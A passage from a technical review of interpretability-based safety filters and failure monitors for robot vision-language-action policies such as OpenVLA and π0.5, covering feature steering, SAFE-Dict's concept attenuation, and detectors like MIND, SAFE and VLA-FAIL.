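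On the real robot, probes on π0.5's language model detected the listed concepts with a median AUROC of 0.998 on one task and 0.992 on the other. They detected every concept, including those for which the dictionary had no reliably named feature. Swann and colleagues review earlier probes on OpenVLA that decoded object positions and actions with more than 90% accuracy at most layers.

These results suggest that a probe is the better choice for a hazard someone has already listed and labelled. An autoencoder can be trained without labels, but MIND needs them to name the features. Unlike a probe, the dictionary can contain features nobody thought to look for, and it splits a hidden state into many parts at once. A filter needs some such decomposition to weaken one part while keeping the rest, although it can also subtract a probe's direction.

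### Pushing a feature while the robot runs

A reliable name shows only that a feature and a concept occur together. Researchers test whether the feature affects the robot by changing the feature during an episode and watching how the robot moves.

Swann and colleagues strengthened two features of π0.5 in simulation by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to every token from the tenth time step on. One feature normally fires when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When they strengthened it, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. The other feature fires while the robot carries something to its destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, where it once pushed a basket out of the way.

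They tried each feature on three tasks but don't report success counts, and they write that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect on the robot. The hovering is still interesting for safety because it is closer to a deliberate pause than anything SAFE-Dict's tests showed. A filter could perhaps respond to danger by strengthening a feature that causes hovering instead of weakening "gasoline". It would need a different response if the robot were already holding the can.

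Ahmed and colleagues ran a more systematic test on OpenVLA. They clamped one feature at 1.5 times its highest value in training and measured the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction. The robot worked on tasks that MIND had not seen, from six to eight starting positions per collection. For comparison, they clamped other features to the same multiple and used a direction fitted to labelled data, like a probe. The table shows six of the fourteen cases.

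| Movement and task collection | No clamp | Chosen feature | Other features | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +x, Spatial | 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| −x, Spatial | 8% | 99% | 3% | 97% |
| +y, Goal | 0% | 97% | 8% | 100% |
| Up, Object | 14% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Down, Spatial | 34% | 68% | 33% | 97% |
| Down, Object | 35% | 54% | 20% | 100% |

In twelve of the fourteen cases, the clamp raised the share from at most 25% to at least 92%. In the eleven of these that involve shifting the arm, the arm ended 5 to 22 centimetres from its normal path after twenty steps. Neither the other features nor random directions of the same length raised the share by more than eight percentage points. For the two exceptions, the downward movements at the bottom of the table, adding up all the features named for the movement raised the share to 100%.

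The fourteen cases cover seven different movements, because some movements occur in several task collections. Some of the clamped features did not have a name that held. When no feature for a movement had such a name, Ahmed and colleagues used the one that agreed best with the movement, as long as its precision was above one half.

Combining features doesn't always help. For movement along −x, one feature raised the share to 99%, but the sum of all the features named for that movement raised it only to 20%. SAFE-Dict weakens up to eight concepts at once, and their effects may not simply add up either.

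MIND's results with random directions also make it somewhat less likely that SAFE-Dict stops dangerous tasks merely by disturbing the model, because random pushes barely changed the measured movements. But they don't rule it out, because Ahmed and colleagues changed a layer in the middle of the network and measured the direction of movement, while SAFE-Dict changes the last layer and its tests measure whether the robot finishes the task.

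Clamping is also nearly the opposite of what SAFE-Dict does. A clamp adds a strong signal even where the feature was inactive, whereas SAFE-Dict's attenuation can only reduce a signal that is already there. If a feature for "moving down" is active during a tenth of the downward movements, weakening it leaves the other nine tenths unchanged. The clamping results therefore show that a feature can start a movement, but not that weakening it would stop one.

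### When the effect has the opposite sign

On π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm along the named axis but in the wrong direction. The robot normally moved along +x in 36% of steps. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature named for +x, the share fell to 6%, compared with 48% when they clamped random features. The name was correct, since the features they tested were active almost only when the robot was about to move in the named direction.

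A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network stores the intended speed s twice, as h₁ = s and h₂ = s, and computes the movement as

a = 3h₂ − h₁.

The movement is 2 for s = 1 and 4 for s = 2. Because h₁ rises with the movement, it predicts the movement perfectly. But if someone sets h₁ to 4 at s = 1 and leaves h₂ at 1, the movement becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the arm moves backwards. If a filter removes 60% of h₁ at s = 1, the movement rises from 2 to 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. The arm moves 30% faster, even though the filter weakened a correctly named direction.

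To find the direction that causes a movement, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient of the action, which is how the action changes when each number in the hidden state changes slightly. All nine named features they tested pointed partly against this gradient. So did four probes trained on labels, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26. Since the probes show the same reversal, the autoencoder is not its cause, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

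The way π0.5 generates movements may explain this. At each refinement step, the model must compute what is still missing from its draft of the movement. A feature that follows the draft would be high when the draft already points along +x, and it would predict the final movement well. But artificially raising this feature might make the network correct in the opposite direction, as it would if the draft had gone too far. On the real robot, 57 to 59% of the variation in the action expert's hidden states at the last refinement step was a copy of the action it was writing, which would fit this explanation. Testing it would require separating the features that follow the draft from those that follow the goal.

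The features that push the arm along +x had poor labels. Of the 20 features best aligned with the gradient, 14 had the label "−x", with a precision between 0.04 and 0.37, far below what MIND's rule accepts. Clamping one of them raised the share of steps along +x from 36% to 100% but reduced the task success rate from 100% to zero. In this part of π0.5, a builder who selected features by their labels would have excluded the ones that steer the arm as intended.

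Attenuating a concept like "moving towards the stove" could therefore bring the arm to the stove faster. Reversing the direction's sign wouldn't prevent this, because SAFE-Dict would still subtract the same vector. A builder would have to nudge the model both ways along each direction and record how the robot moves before deciding whether to weaken or strengthen that direction.

Most of SAFE-Dict's concepts are objects, which have no opposite movement. Weakening an object's concept could still speed up the arm, but you couldn't tell from the test results for π0.5, because a robot can fail a dangerous task by moving too fast as well as by not acting.

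### Other ways to find and steer directions

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steer robots with directions that would fail MIND's naming rule. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, they compare activations inside the network with the vectors the model uses for words. They group directions that lie close to words such as "fast" or "up", and strengthen a group while the robot runs. This changed the behaviour of π0 and OpenVLA in simulation and on a real UR5 arm, without further training.

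These directions come from the network's feed-forward layers, where no individual neuron qualified for a name on OpenVLA under MIND's rule. The methods are not directly comparable because Häon and colleagues work with groups of neurons, but the two results suggest that a direction can influence a movement without reliably indicating it. The π0.5 features have the opposite problem, since they are reliable indicators but have the wrong influence.

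Control also works without an autoencoder. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a linear readout can separate the features that matter for an action. According to Swann and colleagues, the paper then uses control theory to steer the robot with the smallest sufficient change to the hidden state. SAFE-Dict instead removes 60% of a concept however dangerous the situation is. A filter based on the smallest sufficient change could be gentler, but it would need a specific target, such as a maximum speed near the stove, rather than just "less gasoline".

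Khan and colleagues (2025), whose work Swann and colleagues also review, steer VLAs by contrasting examples in the space of autoencoder features. This can change many features at once, and they don't analyse what the features mean, so a successful result wouldn't show which concept was responsible.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) also checks what features mean by clamping them while the robot runs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* does too. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) steers robot models with features that have several dimensions. One direction per feature may not be enough, for example when the feature is an angle. An angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, but a coefficient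 that keeps growing along one direction never does, so representing the angle takes at least two directions. Subtracting only one of them would distort the angle instead of weakening it.

### SAFE-Dict's checks of its own directions

Wen and colleagues tested their directions in three ways. To test whether the directions had the effects their names imply, they kept the filter's usual trigger but weakened only one concept after an alarm. They then measured how much dangerous behaviour fell on tasks involving that concept, and how much success fell on similar tasks where the concept was absent or harmless.

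| Weakened concept | Drop in dangerous behaviour | Drop in harmless success |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 56.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Scissors | 49.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Bleach bottle | 58.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Gasoline | 63.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Average | 57.2 points | 1.4 points |

Wen and colleagues conclude that each direction affects its own hazard and doesn't suppress behaviour in general. The large drops show that a single direction can have a strong effect, but the small losses on harmless tasks are weak evidence that the effect is specific to its hazard. In a task without a hazard, the trigger should rarely fire, and the gasoline coefficient should be close to zero. The filter then subtracts almost nothing, so success would stay high even if a large subtraction along the same direction would ruin any task.

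A better test would weaken each concept on every other concept's tasks. The name "knife" would be justified if weakening that direction reduced dangerous behaviour only on knife tasks. If it also reduced dangerous behaviour on gasoline tasks by 60 points, the effect would not be specific to knives and the name would be misleading. The existing test also lacks a random direction for comparison, which MIND's clamping test includes.

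To test whether the directions match their names, Wen and colleagues ranked episodes they had not used before by the size of a concept's coefficient. Two of them then checked the images and task descriptions of the top ten to see how many matched the concept. On average, 88% did, compared with 26% for random directions and 31% when they shuffled the names. The rate was highest for "gasoline" (93%) and lowest for "child" (84%).

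This is good evidence that the directions carry information about their concepts, and that "gasoline" doesn't merely separate carrying from pouring. But with ten episodes per concept, a single ranking can only give multiples of 10%, so it can't produce the reported 93% and 84%. Those figures may be averages over several rankings, though Wen and colleagues don't mention averaging.

The test also covers only the ten strongest examples, so it doesn't show how often the gasoline coefficient is high in the remaining episodes when gasoline is absent, or low when it is present. MIND's rule is stricter because it counts every firing above the chosen level and requires at least 50. The annotators also used the task descriptions, so an episode could count as a match because its instruction mentions gasoline, even if the camera shows an ordinary container. The result supports the claim that the direction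 follows the concept in words, but doesn't show whether it would respond to the sight of a gasoline can if the instruction didn't mention gasoline.

As a last check, Wen and colleagues rebuilt SAFE-Dict's directions from different sentence templates, such as "move the knife to …" and "pick up the knife and …". Directions for the same concept from different templates were much more alike than directions for different concepts from the same template. This is evidence against the worst case described earlier, in which the directions for gasoline and bowls are almost identical.

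They also ran the filter with dictionaries from two groups of templates. The attack success rates were 8.1% and 8.7%, and the task success rates were 75.6% and 74.9%, so the wording seems to make little difference. According to the paper, the task success rates come from Qwen2.5-VL on the household benchmark IS-Bench, but both are higher than the 66.5% that this model reached there without the filter. These rates are much closer to OpenVLA's results with the filter on the LIBERO tasks, where attack success was 7.8% and task success was 75.8%. If they come from OpenVLA, the check shows that the wording matters little for the robot model, but it doesn't test the planner.

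## Can the same signals warn that a movement is failing?

A robot given a harmless instruction, such as putting a pot on the stove and a lid on the pot, can still spill hot water on someone if its grip slips. SAFE-Dict cannot detect the slip, because the concepts "pot" and "stove" are the same whether or not the grip holds. Most VLA systems cannot detect such failures or respond to them, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025).

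MIND monitors its named features, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", for signs of these failures. It learns the features' patterns of activity in successful and failed attempts, and raises an alarm when the current activity starts to resemble a failure. It does not change the policy's hidden states or movements.

### From features to an alarm

At every step, the monitor records five numbers for each named feature. The first is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. The next three are the shares of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and the fifth is its switching rate, the share of the last 16 frames in which it turned on or off.

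The switching rate distinguishes patterns that can look the same in the other numbers. A feature for "arm going down next" that is on in every second frame has been on for half of the last 16 frames, and so has one that was on for eight frames and then off for the next eight. But the switching rate is 1 for the first pattern and 1/16 for the second. An arm that hovers above the table, repeatedly starting to descend and stopping, would produce the first pattern.

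The monitor multiplies each recorded number z by a weight w and adds up the results:

s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights so that the score s is low in successful attempts and high in failing ones. In failed attempts, they use only the frames from the "failure onset" onward, since the robot may have done everything right until then. The onset is the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful attempts have reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever comes first. For example, if 90% of successful attempts have grasped the bowl by step 40, an attempt that never grasps it counts as failing from step 40 at the latest.

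The threshold is the score at which 5% of successful training attempts would cause a false alarm. The monitor raises the alarm when the score stays above this threshold for three frames in a row, so a single odd frame does not trigger it.

### Which concepts caused the alarm

Because the score is a sum, its distance from the average score in successful attempts splits exactly into one term per recorded number:

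s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

The bars mark averages over all frames of the successful training attempts. A concept's contribution is the sum of the terms for all features that share its name.

In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, a robot has to pick up a black bowl but closes its gripper before reaching it. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or the timing of the grasp wrong. The next table uses invented numbers for such a case.

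| Recorded number | Average in successes | Now | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gripper closing next", share of last 16 frames | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4 | 2.0 |
| "Bowl grasped", share of last 64 frames | 0.50 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| "Arm going down next", switching rate | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "Gripper near bowl", share of last 16 frames | 0.30 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 4.3. If the average successful score is −3, the current score is 1.3, which exceeds a threshold of 0. The policy was about to close the gripper without representing the bowl as near or grasped, so MIND reports an early decision to close rather than a misjudged position.

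The split is exact, but it compares each frame with the average of all successful frames, not just those at the same stage. At the start of any attempt, the robot hasn't grasped the bowl, so "bowl grasped" contributes 1.5 even if the attempt later succeeds. With all four numbers at zero, the score would be −1.7, too low for an alarm. But if something else raised an alarm early, the missing grasp could rank high in the explanation even though nobody would expect a grasp yet.

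The diagnosis also relies on a feature being inactive. MIND's naming rule allows features that miss most occurrences of their concept, so an inactive "gripper near bowl" feature is weak evidence about what the policy represents. The rule also checks each name against the real positions in the simulator. If the policy wrongly represented the bowl as under the gripper, a feature that tracked this error would fire when the gripper wasn't near the bowl, and might not qualify for the name. MIND could then report a misjudged position as an early decision to close the gripper, although it is supposed to distinguish the two.

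In one recorded OpenVLA failure, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had become inactive. MIND lists these features together on a separate line, and an operator can learn little from them except that something is unusual.

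### Detection in simulation

To test whether the names reduce accuracy, Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with a dense monitor, which uses the full hidden state and its running averages. Both used the same failure labels and method for setting thresholds. The AUROC here measures how well the scores separate failed attempts from successful ones, and 0.5 again means guessing.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, dense | False alarms, named features | False alarms, dense |
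|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 | 3% | 6% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3% | 2% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% | 7% |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 | 4% | 4% |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 | 2% | 3% |
| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% | 13% |

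On π0.5 in simulation, MIND raised about three false alarms in 88 successful attempts, compared with about five for the dense monitor, a difference that could easily be chance. MIND caught 99% of the 77 failures, while the dense monitor caught 95%, and its median alarm came 10 steps after the onset instead of 25.

Ahmed and colleagues got the best detection result, 0.991 for π0.5 in simulation, by scoring the named features with a tree-based model, not the linear one. The tree-based model's output isn't a weighted sum, so the exact split into concepts applies only to the linear model.

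A similar trade-off appears on OpenVLA. A variant that takes the highest of three scores, only one of which is the simple linear score, raised the AUROC to 0.93 on Object and 0.97 on Goal. Each collection had only 20 to 25 failed episodes, and the margins of error still overlap with those of the dense monitor.

Failed OpenVLA attempts run until the step limit, which gives the score more time to reach a high value and may have raised the AUROC of both monitors. But MIND responds to more than elapsed time. On OpenVLA, it raised an alarm 17 to 28 steps after the onset, while a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt lasts longer than 95% of successful ones took 49 to 148 steps. At about six actions a second, MIND's delay is still three to five seconds, which is long enough for a tilted pot to spill.

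On LingBot-VLA, the monitors saw only the first six or eight frames of each attempt, so they couldn't use its length to tell whether it would fail. In 58 of the 91 failed pot lifts, the robot first grasped the pot correctly with both arms, so in most cases nothing had gone wrong yet in the frames the monitors saw. All 24 failed bell presses ended with the arm short of the bell, and MIND did somewhat better than the dense monitor on that task.

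### Detection on a real robot

The real robot, a Franka arm with a robotic hand, failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for MIND's AUROC runs from 0.44 to 0.95 on the stove task and from 0.33 to 0.86 on the cup task. These intervals and the dense monitor's all include 0.5, so neither method clearly beat guessing.

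Ahmed and colleagues had specified several other variants before fitting any. The best one on the stove task, which averages three kinds of score, reached an AUROC of 0.84. It caught 8 of the 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, with one false alarm in eight successful attempts. Specifying the variants in advance prevents adjusting them to fit the results, but picking the best afterwards still favours one that scored well by luck. A different variant did best on the cup task, with an AUROC of 0.70. It raised an alarm in all six attempts that went wrong at the second cup, but missed the four that went wrong at the first.

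The paper attributes the weak results to short recordings. The operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14% of its frames show the failure, compared with 64 to 66% on OpenVLA. To check whether the small number of attempts caused the weak results, the paper tested equally small samples of the OpenVLA episodes, and the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00.

This makes the number of attempts an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't confirm that the short recordings are the cause, because the real robot also used a different model, different tasks and a real camera. Cutting the OpenVLA failures off two seconds after the onset would test that explanation directly, using only the period that matters most for preventing harm. If the AUROC then fell to about 0.7, the simulated results would depend on letting failures continue for longer than a careful operator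 would allow.

### How often the explanation is right

After an alarm, the language model Qwen2.5-7B turns the record into a short note. Its input lists when each named concept was active, what a successful attempt would have shown by then, and which concepts contributed most to the alarm. The input doesn't include the camera images.

On OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and moving matched the record. The ranking of concepts was also fairly stable. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor on resampled data, an alarm's top concept typically stayed in the top three in 90 to 95% of the refits. But a note can match the record and still be wrong about the robot. Judged against the simulator, the notes named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. A mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16, so the language model made the notes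 more fluent but did not improve their accuracy.

On the real robot, the notes gave the right failure type for 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked, and the rule did so for 4. The most common confusion was between a lid the robot never grasped and one it grasped but didn't place, because features for holding the lid sometimes fired briefly when the hand was empty. On the cups, the notes were right for 4 of 10 failures, but they marked only one or two of the eight successful attempts as normal.

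Ahmed and colleagues trace the errors to the list of concepts, which omits some of the stages that distinguish one failure from another. A longer list could help on OpenVLA. It may not be enough for π0.5, because they found that a linear readout can't detect those stages in the part of the model that generates movement.

Another approach looks for features that accompany a particular kind of failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are more active in clean successes or in "hallucination failures", in which the policy presumably acts on a state of the scene that doesn't exist. A feature that is more active in these failures would indicate the failure type without the need to infer it from grasps and movements, but someone has to define and label each type first.

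### Detectors without named concepts

The best-known dense detector is *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to SAFE-Dict. It feeds the last layer's hidden state into a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and adds up these numbers over the attempt. Suppose the output is 0.1 while things go well and 0.9 after the robot drops an object. After 60 steps, the total is 6 if nothing goes wrong and 14 if the robot drops the object after step 50. Since the total also grows in successful attempts, the alarm threshold changes over time.

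SAFE needs only a label for whether each training attempt succeeded, not when it began to fail. Its main test is also harder than MIND's, because it uses tasks absent from the detector's training. On such tasks, SAFE's AUROC averaged 0.78 over four combinations of policy and simulator, against 0.74 for the best rival method. On OpenVLA, SAFE's AUROC was 0.73. These scores don't mean that MIND is better, because Gu and colleagues used longer tasks and cut all attempts at a task to the same length, so the detector could gain no advantage from failures lasting longer. Ahmed and colleagues built their own dense monitor, so nobody appears to have run SAFE and MIND on the same episodes.

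SAFE also performed poorly on a real robot, where no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks. Gu and colleagues had recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and let every attempt at a task run for the same time, so short recordings can't explain this result. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on varied real tasks have too little in common. The same problem could limit MIND on real robots, where each of its monitors has so far covered only one task.

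A change of surroundings makes detection even harder. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated SAFE with additional scenes that included distracting objects and with reworded instructions. On a real robot running π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, from 0.41 to 0.54. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because most attempts failed.

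Later dense detectors have improved on SAFE. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that learns which moments of an attempt best indicate failure. On new tasks with π0.5, its balanced accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher than SAFE's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes classified correctly.

VLA-FAIL needs no examples of failure at all. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two signals and raise an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. The first measures how unusual the last layer's hidden state f is compared with the policy's training data:

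(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Here μ is the average hidden state and Σ describes how the numbers in a hidden state usually vary. If those numbers vary independently, the formula divides each deviation from the average by its usual size and squares the result. A deviation of 1 then adds 100 to the total if the usual size is 0.1, but only 0.01 if it is 10.

The second signal comes from the policy's planned actions, not its hidden state. Policies like π0.5 usually plan a new chunk of actions before finishing the old one. VLA-FAIL compares the overlapping parts and divides the difference by the distance the arm is about to cover. A 4-centimetre disagreement counts as 0.4 during a 10-centimetre movement and as 0.8 during a 5-centimetre one. A single change of plan is normal, so VLA-FAIL smooths the signal over time.

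Using both signals adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each pass through the model. On simulated tasks with π0.5, comparing plans alone detected failures slightly better than combining the signals, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.75 against 0.72, while the hidden state alone reached 0.64. On a second model, X-VLA, comparing plans was again more accurate, but the hidden state gave earlier warnings. Monitoring the policy's output can therefore work at least as well for detecting failing movements as reading its internal activity, although the advantage on π0.5 is within the margins of error.

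Seligmann and colleagues note that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's plans agree and its hidden state looks ordinary. For the same reason, it might miss a gripper that closes too early with a steady plan. MIND could catch the early closing by detecting that "closing next" is present while "near bowl" is absent, but a dense monitor trained on failures might catch it too.

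| | MIND | SAFE | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Named features, mostly from middle layers | Last layer's full hidden state | Last layer's full hidden state and overlapping plans |
| What it needs | Successes, failures and their onsets, and a label for every concept | Successes and failures, labelled by outcome | The policy's training data and some attempts for setting thresholds |
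| What the alarm includes | The concepts that contributed most | A score | Which of the two signals fired |

### Warning while the robot can still recover

Sparse features and the full hidden state also performed almost equally in a second comparison. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long household tasks. The AUROC for predicting the outcome was 0.81 with sparse autoencoder features and 0.80 with the full hidden state.

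They also measured whether the warnings came in time. They ran the policy several times in the simulator from saved moments of each failed attempt. The point of no return is the moment after which the policy's recovery rate in these runs stays at or below about 10%. Up to that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with sparse features and 0.65 with the full hidden state, a difference well within the margins of error. The next table gives the results for the sparse features.

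| Predicted failure probability that triggers the alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures detected before the point of no return | Median steps left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put away a book but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. A predictor would therefore beat guessing just by recognising the task from the camera image, which may explain part of the AUROC of 0.68 that Rogers and colleagues found in the first 80 steps.

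Their test is a better guide to preventing harm than MIND's AUROC of 0.991, which also counts alarms raised after the failure has begun. On OpenVLA, only 7 to 21% of the alarms from MIND's three-score variant came before the failure began, compared with 29 to 38% of the dense monitor's alarms on Spatial and Object. Ahmed and colleagues count this in MIND's favour because it suggests that the alarms respond to the failure itself and not to incidental differences between episodes. But an operator needs an early alarm in attempts that do fail, and MIND hasn't been tested against a point of no return.

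Naming the concepts has so far made little difference to detection. It may reduce false alarms slightly, but its clearest benefit is that an engineer can see which concepts set off an alarm and look for a pattern across many failures. During a single attempt, an alarm could justify stopping the arm or calling the operator. Choosing whether to retry the grasp or put the object down would require a diagnosis that is right far more often than one time in three.

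## Which dangers would it miss?

SAFE-Dict can stop a danger only if the policy represents it in the hidden state, the dictionary has a direction for it, and the trigger score rises above the threshold. The next table applies these conditions to four kitchen dangers.

| Danger | Does the policy represent it? | Is it in the dictionary? | Does the score respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the gasoline can on the lit stove" | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
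| "Put the can on the stove", with "gasoline" only on the label | Unknown | Yes | Only if the policy represents the label |
| Diesel, when the dictionary lists only gasoline | Probably | No | Only if diesel looks enough like gasoline to the network |
| A water glass slammed onto a plate | Perhaps | Yes, as "glass" | No |

### Does the policy represent the danger?

Some policies barely use their instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways, from the camera angle to the wording of the instruction, and measured how much the success of ten policies fell. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. To check whether this was because the policies understand language well, Fei and colleagues also left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA,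 still completed about as many tasks in the Object collection as it did with the original instruction. When they asked for a different object, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

A policy can often infer the task from the scene alone. According to *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received only images succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also received instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test that replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0, with an add-on from the paper, still completed 96.2% of the Object tasks but only 5.4% of the Goal tasks, presumably because the Goal scenes look too alike to reveal the task. The training data may be partly responsible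 for this reliance on the scene. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training sets were linguistically unique.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) explains the problem with Bayes' rule, which in this case gives

p(a | o, l) ∝ p(a | o) · p(l | a, o).

The probability of an action, given the image and the instruction, is proportional to how likely the action is from the image alone, multiplied by how well the instruction fits it. Suppose that in 99% of the demonstrations in one kitchen the pot goes on the stove, and in 1% it goes in the sink. If the user's instruction fits the sink ten times better, the products are 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the stove and 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 for the sink, so the policy still puts the pot on the stove with a probability of 91%.

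But a policy can represent an instruction without following it. OpenVLA, one of the two robot models in SAFE-Dict's main test, does react to wording: rewording instructions cut its success rate from 76.5% to 26.8%. Its hidden state also very likely carries some information about words like "gasoline", because the filter cut attack success on OpenVLA to 7.8% with little effect on harmless tasks.

π0.5 is a clearer case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies they tested closed it almost exclusively at the place where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. The network had apparently located the object more often than that, because the attention from its name to the image followed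 it to the new place.

To find out what prevented the arm from following the moved object, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network in turn. By a stricter count, the unmodified π0.5 reached the object in 29 episodes. Blocking the instruction from reaching the image patches reduced this number to 0, while blocking its direct path to the part that computes the movement raised it to 64. The instruction therefore helps π0.5 find the object in the image, but it also draws the arm towards the familiar place, and this second effect is usually stronger.

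SAFE-Dict could miss a danger that the instruction doesn't mention. Suppose someone has swapped a bottle of water and a bottle of bleach, and the user asks for the water. The robot reaches for the water's usual place and brings the bleach. Nothing in the request is dangerous, so SAFE-Dict could detect the problem only if the sight of the bleach bottle activated the "bleach bottle" direction.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a direction learned from sentences activates when the camera shows a hazard that the instruction doesn't name. Libero-Harm tests the reverse case, in which the instruction names gasoline that isn't in the scene. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with pairs of tasks that require the same movement but differ in risk, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. As four policies trained only on the safe tasks got better at them,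 they also carried out more of the dangerous ones. But the instruction changes along with the object or its destination, so it always names the hazard. The same simulator could test the response to unnamed hazards if the wording stayed fixed while the scene changed.

The filter may not pass. In π0.5, the route that guides the arm to an object starts from the object's name in the instruction, so it has no starting point for a hazard that the instruction doesn't name. Training also does little to make the policy represent the label, because a demonstrator moves a can of gasoline in much the same way as a can of water.

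A policy can respond to a word without understanding the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that had learned to associate the word "red" with moving down, so the word could trigger that movement even when the red object was at the top. Similarly, the coefficient for "gasoline" could depend only on the word, not on what is in the scene.

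Two studies that read the state of the scene from OpenVLA had more encouraging results, although neither included hazards. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of OpenVLA's language model. The probes predicted facts such as whether the bowl was on the plate or in the gripper, with above 90% accuracy in most layers.

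This accuracy is less impressive than it seems. The probes were trained on only 50 successful episodes in which everything except two bowls started in the same place, and the paper says that this made the test easy. The researchers also kept every fact that was true in 1% to 99% of the frames. If a fact is true in 5% of them, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time. They had to drop whether the stove was on, because it never was, but a filter meant to keep gasoline away from a lit stove would need that fact.

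In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenVLA's hidden states contain information about the near future. They used probes to predict how the model's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. Probes given the hidden states did better than probes given only the current encoding, so the network seems to compute something about what happens next. They suggest splitting the predicted change into named features so that a person could veto an action before the robot carries it out. This might help with dangers that come from an action's outcome, such as a spill, but they only outline the idea.

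Whether a policy encodes a given danger may also depend on the model. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that vision-language models trained on the same robot data vary considerably in how much they rely on visual cues. In the early layers, a familiar scene shifts the representation of the coming action towards the usual task, and only some models correct this in later layers. SAFE-Dict reads the last layer, so it could find a danger in one model and miss the same danger in another.

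Newer policies do better on altered tasks. ABot-M0, the policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), completed 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks and 83.86% of those with reworded instructions, compared with 15.6% and 23.0% for OpenVLA. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that the policy understands all variations in language. A policy that ignored its instructions would also do well when they were reworded.

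### Does the dictionary have a direction for it?

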